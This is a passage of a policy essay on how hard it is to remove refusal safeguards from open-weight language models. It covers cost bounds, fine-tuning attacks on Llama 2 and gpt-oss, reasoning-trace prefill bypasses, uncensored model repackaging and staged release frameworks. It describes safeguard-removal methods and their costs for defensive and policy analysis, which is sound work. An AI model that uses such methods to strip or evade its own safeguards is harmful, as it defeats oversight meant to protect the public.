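The second omission is especially serious for a reasoning model. A certificate might establish that fine-tuning away the model's refusals takes 10,000 GPU-hours, even though an attacker could bypass them in seconds by writing the opening of its reasoning trace.

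### When a narrow bound is still worth having

A bound against one specific attack is most useful when attackers can't use any other. A company that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service chooses the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps, so a proof about that exact procedure would cover everything its customers can do to the weights. Chen and colleagues' bound also suits this setting better, because the company can add the noise itself and reject any model whose weights have moved too far. The distance the weights may move is currently too small for much useful training, but larger models seem to tolerate more noise, and Chen and colleagues found that training with noise increases this tolerance.

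Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where somebody is. In the safety case, a user can weaken a model's refusals by accident when he runs a standard fine-tuning program on harmless data. He won't split layers or search for a faster version of the weights, so SpecDef's results apply to him. But SpecDef protects the refusals by preventing him from fine-tuning the model at all. A version that blocked only harmful training would be far more useful, and the February paper leaves that to future work.

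Against a determined local attacker, a bound that covers only one attack is valuable only if that attack is the cheapest one available to him. Its value also depends on how much the attack costs without the defense. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. DLR-Lock's measured factor of 6.4 would raise the cost of a $20 attack to $128.

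A useful certificate would state the attacker's budget in GPU-hours or money rather than in updates, because updates vary in how much compute they use and an attacker can make each one do more. Sakamoto and colleagues' definition rightly compares GPU-hours and includes the failed trials an attacker needs to find good settings. The certificate would also have to define success by what the model can do afterwards, since a low loss on some harmful examples doesn't guarantee useful answers, and require that the model keep most of its general ability. It would also have to give the chance that a single run beats the bound, so that a reader could work out the odds for an attacker who makes a hundred attempts.

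A certificate of tamper resistance might read as follows, with invented numbers. An attacker who uses less than 5,000 GPU-hours, including preparation and failed trials, has less than a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of cutting refusals below 50% while keeping 90% of the model's general score. The attacker starts from the released weights, or from any version that gives the same answers, and trains by gradient descent with any optimiser and any data. The certificate assumes that a named mathematical problem is hard, and it doesn't cover prefills, edited traces, changes to activations, supplied documents or training a new model.

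No published proof comes close to such a guarantee for a full-sized language model. Existing proofs cover either an attacker who follows a fixed procedure or weight changes far smaller than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

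## What removal costs and what delay is worth

No one has proved a minimum cost for stripping a full-sized model's refusals, so estimates have to start from what people have spent doing it. These figures are only upper bounds on the minimum, but they are still useful to developers, because a safeguard that one person removed for $200 won't stop anyone else who has $200 and the same skills.

### Prices so far

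In 2023 researchers used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights. The computing cost less than $200, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that the model's refusal rate fell to about 1%. He adds that large open-weight models have lost their safeguards within days of release, and that targeted removal of safeguards has worked on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. But he says the process is uncertain at that scale and often makes the model worse.

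For some tasks, a model has no effective safeguards for an attacker to remove. In July 2026, days before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted version. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attacks on software or carry out offensive operations.

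K3 was limited by its ability. On 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such work. It never ran code of its own choice on the target, which the strongest closed models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers also tried it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and triggering an alarm carried no penalty.

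UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the comparison is mostly about ability.

Refusal does make a modest difference in other areas. Hadley's organisation put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, once each and without jailbreaks. The models refused outright 57% of the time. They complied 17% of the time when the request stated a harmful purpose, and 42% when the same request mentioned research. Two of the 27 were copies whose safety training other people had already removed, and these complied 89% and 100% of the time.

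### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers had usually described the risk of an open release by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought refusal rates were the wrong measure, because a determined attacker will change the model first. Their pre-release test of gpt-oss therefore assumed an attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

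A copy of the model trained to comply had a refusal rate of nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment its scores on general tests held up. The model had a web browser for further training in biology and a computer terminal for further training in cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss's scores with two baselines. The first was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below the threshold too. The second was a group of open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. If these could do nearly as much, releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had.

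In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training brought almost no improvement. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help, and most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. Every model failed every simulated network unless it received hints.

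OpenAI considered both yardsticks before the release. It cited its advisers' conclusion about the threshold and the finding that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, which biased the comparison against gpt-oss. But they may have underestimated what a real attacker could do, because their training sets were small, their software for running the model was simple, and they did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

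Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a more basic problem with judging a release by what it adds to existing models, which is that small increases add up. Suppose developers consider it acceptable for a new model to score three points higher than the best open one on some test of dangerous ability. After ten such releases, the best open model scores 30 points higher than the original one did, though no single release broke the rule. Wallace and colleagues therefore also want developers to consider the absolute level of risk.

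### The cheapest of three routes

The OpenAI team gave its imaginary attacker one model to work on, but a real attacker can choose. He can remove the safeguard, teach the dangerous skill to a model that lacks it, or use a different model whose safeguards are weaker. If he is sensible, he takes the cheapest route, so

protection ≤ min(R, L, S)

R is the cost of removing or getting around the safeguard, L is the cost of relearning the capability, and S is the cost of switching. Each includes what the attacker loses if they end up with a less capable model. R must cover every way past the safeguard, including text written into the reasoning trace.

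L is always finite, because an attacker can in principle train a new model, but a developer can try to raise L. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested methods for deleting a skill from a finished model. The deletion had to survive hostile fine-tuning, survive the removal of refusal and leave neighbouring skills alone. None of the methods tested met all three conditions.

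The invented figures below show how the three costs interact. The first column describes a model with ordinary refusal training. In the second, its developer has made removing the safeguards 100 times as expensive. In the third, another company has since released an almost equally capable model with weak safeguards.

| Route | Ordinary refusal | Removal 100 times harder | After a rival's release |
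|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the safeguard (R) | $1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Relearn the capability (L) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Switch to another model (S) | $3,000 | $3,000 | $100 |
| Most the safeguard can add to his costs | $1,000 | $3,000 | $100 |

A hundredfold improvement in tamper resistance only triples the protection, because the attacker would rather use a weaker model if removing the safeguard costs more than $3,000. A competitor's decision then eliminates nearly all of that protection, although the safeguard has not changed.

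Substitutes can appear quickly. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 2026. On August 14, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which by Z.AI's own measurements scored 54% on the exploit test where K3 had scored 32%. A developer therefore can't count on its model staying the most attractive one for long, though these scores don't show that GLM-5.3 had weaker safeguards.

If a rival model already offers the same dangerous ability without refusing, stronger safeguards on the new model protect almost nobody, but releasing it also does little extra harm. OpenAI's second yardstick is based on this reasoning.

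### One pays, the rest download

These figures describe one attacker working alone. Suppose that no other model will do, and somebody spends $100,000 to strip this one and then posts the result. If 10,000 people use his copy and finding it costs each of them $5 in time and bandwidth, the average cost is

$100,000 / 10,000 + $5 = $15

The later users pay only the $5. Tamper resistance can change how long they wait for someone who has the money and skill to remove the safeguards and wants to share the result. If 50 such people a year are willing to spend $1,000, the average wait for the first is about a week. If one person every two years is willing to spend $100,000, the average wait is two years, unless a good substitute arrives sooner. These rates are invented as well, and nobody knows the real ones.

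People share models after removing their refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool that automates the removal came out in November 2025.

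Other counts give different totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, puts the number made with one method at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The totals depend heavily on definitions and search methods. 10a Labs had a language model sort its results and never checked the sorting against human judgments, and download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. But all three sources describe thousands of models and rapid growth, which is enough to show that later users rarely need to remove safeguards themselves.

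Taking down the original models does little to remove repackaged copies, which sit in separate accounts and on separate sites. Mostly different people strip the safeguards and repackage the models, with only 24% overlap. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, so pressuring a few repackagers would do more than pressuring the 1,055 or more people who make originals. One of those three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that models it repackaged are still in circulation.

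### The price of running the largest models

About 41% of the models that 10a Labs counted have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop. The most capable models are much larger. The developer's page for *GLM-5.3*, for example, lists 753 billion weights. At one byte per weight, just storing them would take ten graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. For now, few people can run a model of that size at home.

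Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", and says that it disappears once anyone with suitable hardware offers the stripped model as a service. Hosted prices support this claim. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at the institute's simulated company network, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those are advertised prices for the original models, but 10a Labs found a company that already sells access to stripped ones alongside mainstream products.

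Even so, a hosting company has an address, a payment system and customer records, unlike someone running a model in a spare room. Hadley wants hosting companies to check customers who run stripped models on a large scale. Because hardware is expensive, some people who misuse models will rent it from these companies, which can watch for misuse.

### The case for imperfect safeguards

A safeguard can be useful even if it can't withstand an expert. Many people who might misuse a model will not look for a modified one, and a refusal can stop someone acting on impulse. A safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning also protects businesses that would otherwise weaken their model without noticing.

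Delay may also have value, as it did for game publishers. But a dangerous capability stays useful to an attacker for longer than a few weeks, so delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

In cybersecurity, defenders can make use of a delay. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. UK AISI describes this gap as time for defenders with the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If defenders had a four-month lead and a new open model's refusals held for another two months, they would have six months to prepare. Refusals that fail within days add almost no time, and UK AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

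The value of a delay also depends on what defenders have to do. They can patch a program within days of learning about a flaw, though many users install the patch late. Stockpiling medicines or improving the detection of new diseases takes years, so a two-month delay would matter much less.

### The case that they mislead

Hadley worries that companies are publishing models whose behaviour they can no longer control, and that they would not discover this through the usual release process. A reassuring refusal score can make the problem worse. Tse and colleagues warn that the methods used to evaluate safeguards can lead reviewers to overestimate how durable they are. The TamperBench results support this warning, since every model failed, including five with special defences. A developer that believed the original claims about one of those defences might have released a model it would otherwise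 have held back.

Hadley doesn't oppose open weights, but he wants developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results. He says he knows of no major open-weight release that has done this, but OpenAI did it for gpt-oss, publishing both the modified model's near-zero refusal rate and what it could do. OpenAI didn't report the cheapest way to reach that rate or what it would cost an outsider, so the study is little help in judging how hard gpt-oss's refusals are to remove.

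*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restricting the distribution of weights because this misses the real weakness: fine-tuning also defeats the safeguards of closed models whenever the company sells it as a service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts this but notes that once the weights are public, removal is far cheaper and can't be undone. MAIAM's argument is better, since a company can at least withdraw a fine-tuning service that people abuse.

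Refusals also have drawbacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate a break-in to its systems after leading American models declined to help. Police and security researchers have legitimate uses for models that don't refuse. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever.

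The two views of partial resistance conflict less than they seem to. A developer can include a safeguard because it stops careless or impulsive users, but judge whether the model is safe to release as if the safeguard weren't there. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss. The risk is that a developer also treats the safeguard as a reason to release a model that would be too dangerous without it.

### How developers and institutes decide

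In November 2026 Tse and colleagues at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI turned this principle into a procedure with three zones. A model is in the green zone, and suitable for full release, only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone had removed its refusals or trained it for harm. In the yellow zone the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. Because nobody can monitor downloaded copies, the framework sets stricter limits for open models, so an ability that a company could safely offer through a hosted service may be too dangerous to publish as weights.

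Tse and colleagues also ask developers to repeat their tests after any important change to the model or its tools, and to review from time to time whether small increases have added up to a large one. These reviews address the same gradual ratcheting that worried the OpenAI team. But the framework leaves the decisive judgment, how much risk is acceptable, to each developer, and developers compete with one another.

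The UK AI Security Institute gives similar advice. Its researchers consider two techniques among the most important: curating the training data to reduce the danger, and auditing the model with full access to its weights to measure it. The audits should include hostile fine-tuning. The Institute also points out that a developer who regrets a release can slow the model's spread by stopping further downloads, and may persuade people to abandon it by releasing a better and safer successor. Attackers have no reason to switch unless the new model is also more useful to them.

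Z.AI had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access first. When it announced the model in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese company had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. On the day of the announcement, Z.AI also opened a public list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects.

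The partners gained a two-week head start, which is not long to repair flaws on that scale. A staged release can also let a developer change its mind, but only if it is prepared to cancel the last step. Z.AI acknowledged that after that step it would have no control over how people used or modified the model.

Z.AI published the weights, and its page for the model has recorded 410,074 downloads in a month. On that page, Z.AI says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and gives detailed scores, which are more than double those of GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws. The page includes no refusal rates or results from attempts to remove the safeguards, the kind of evidence that Z.AI would ask for in its own framework three months later.
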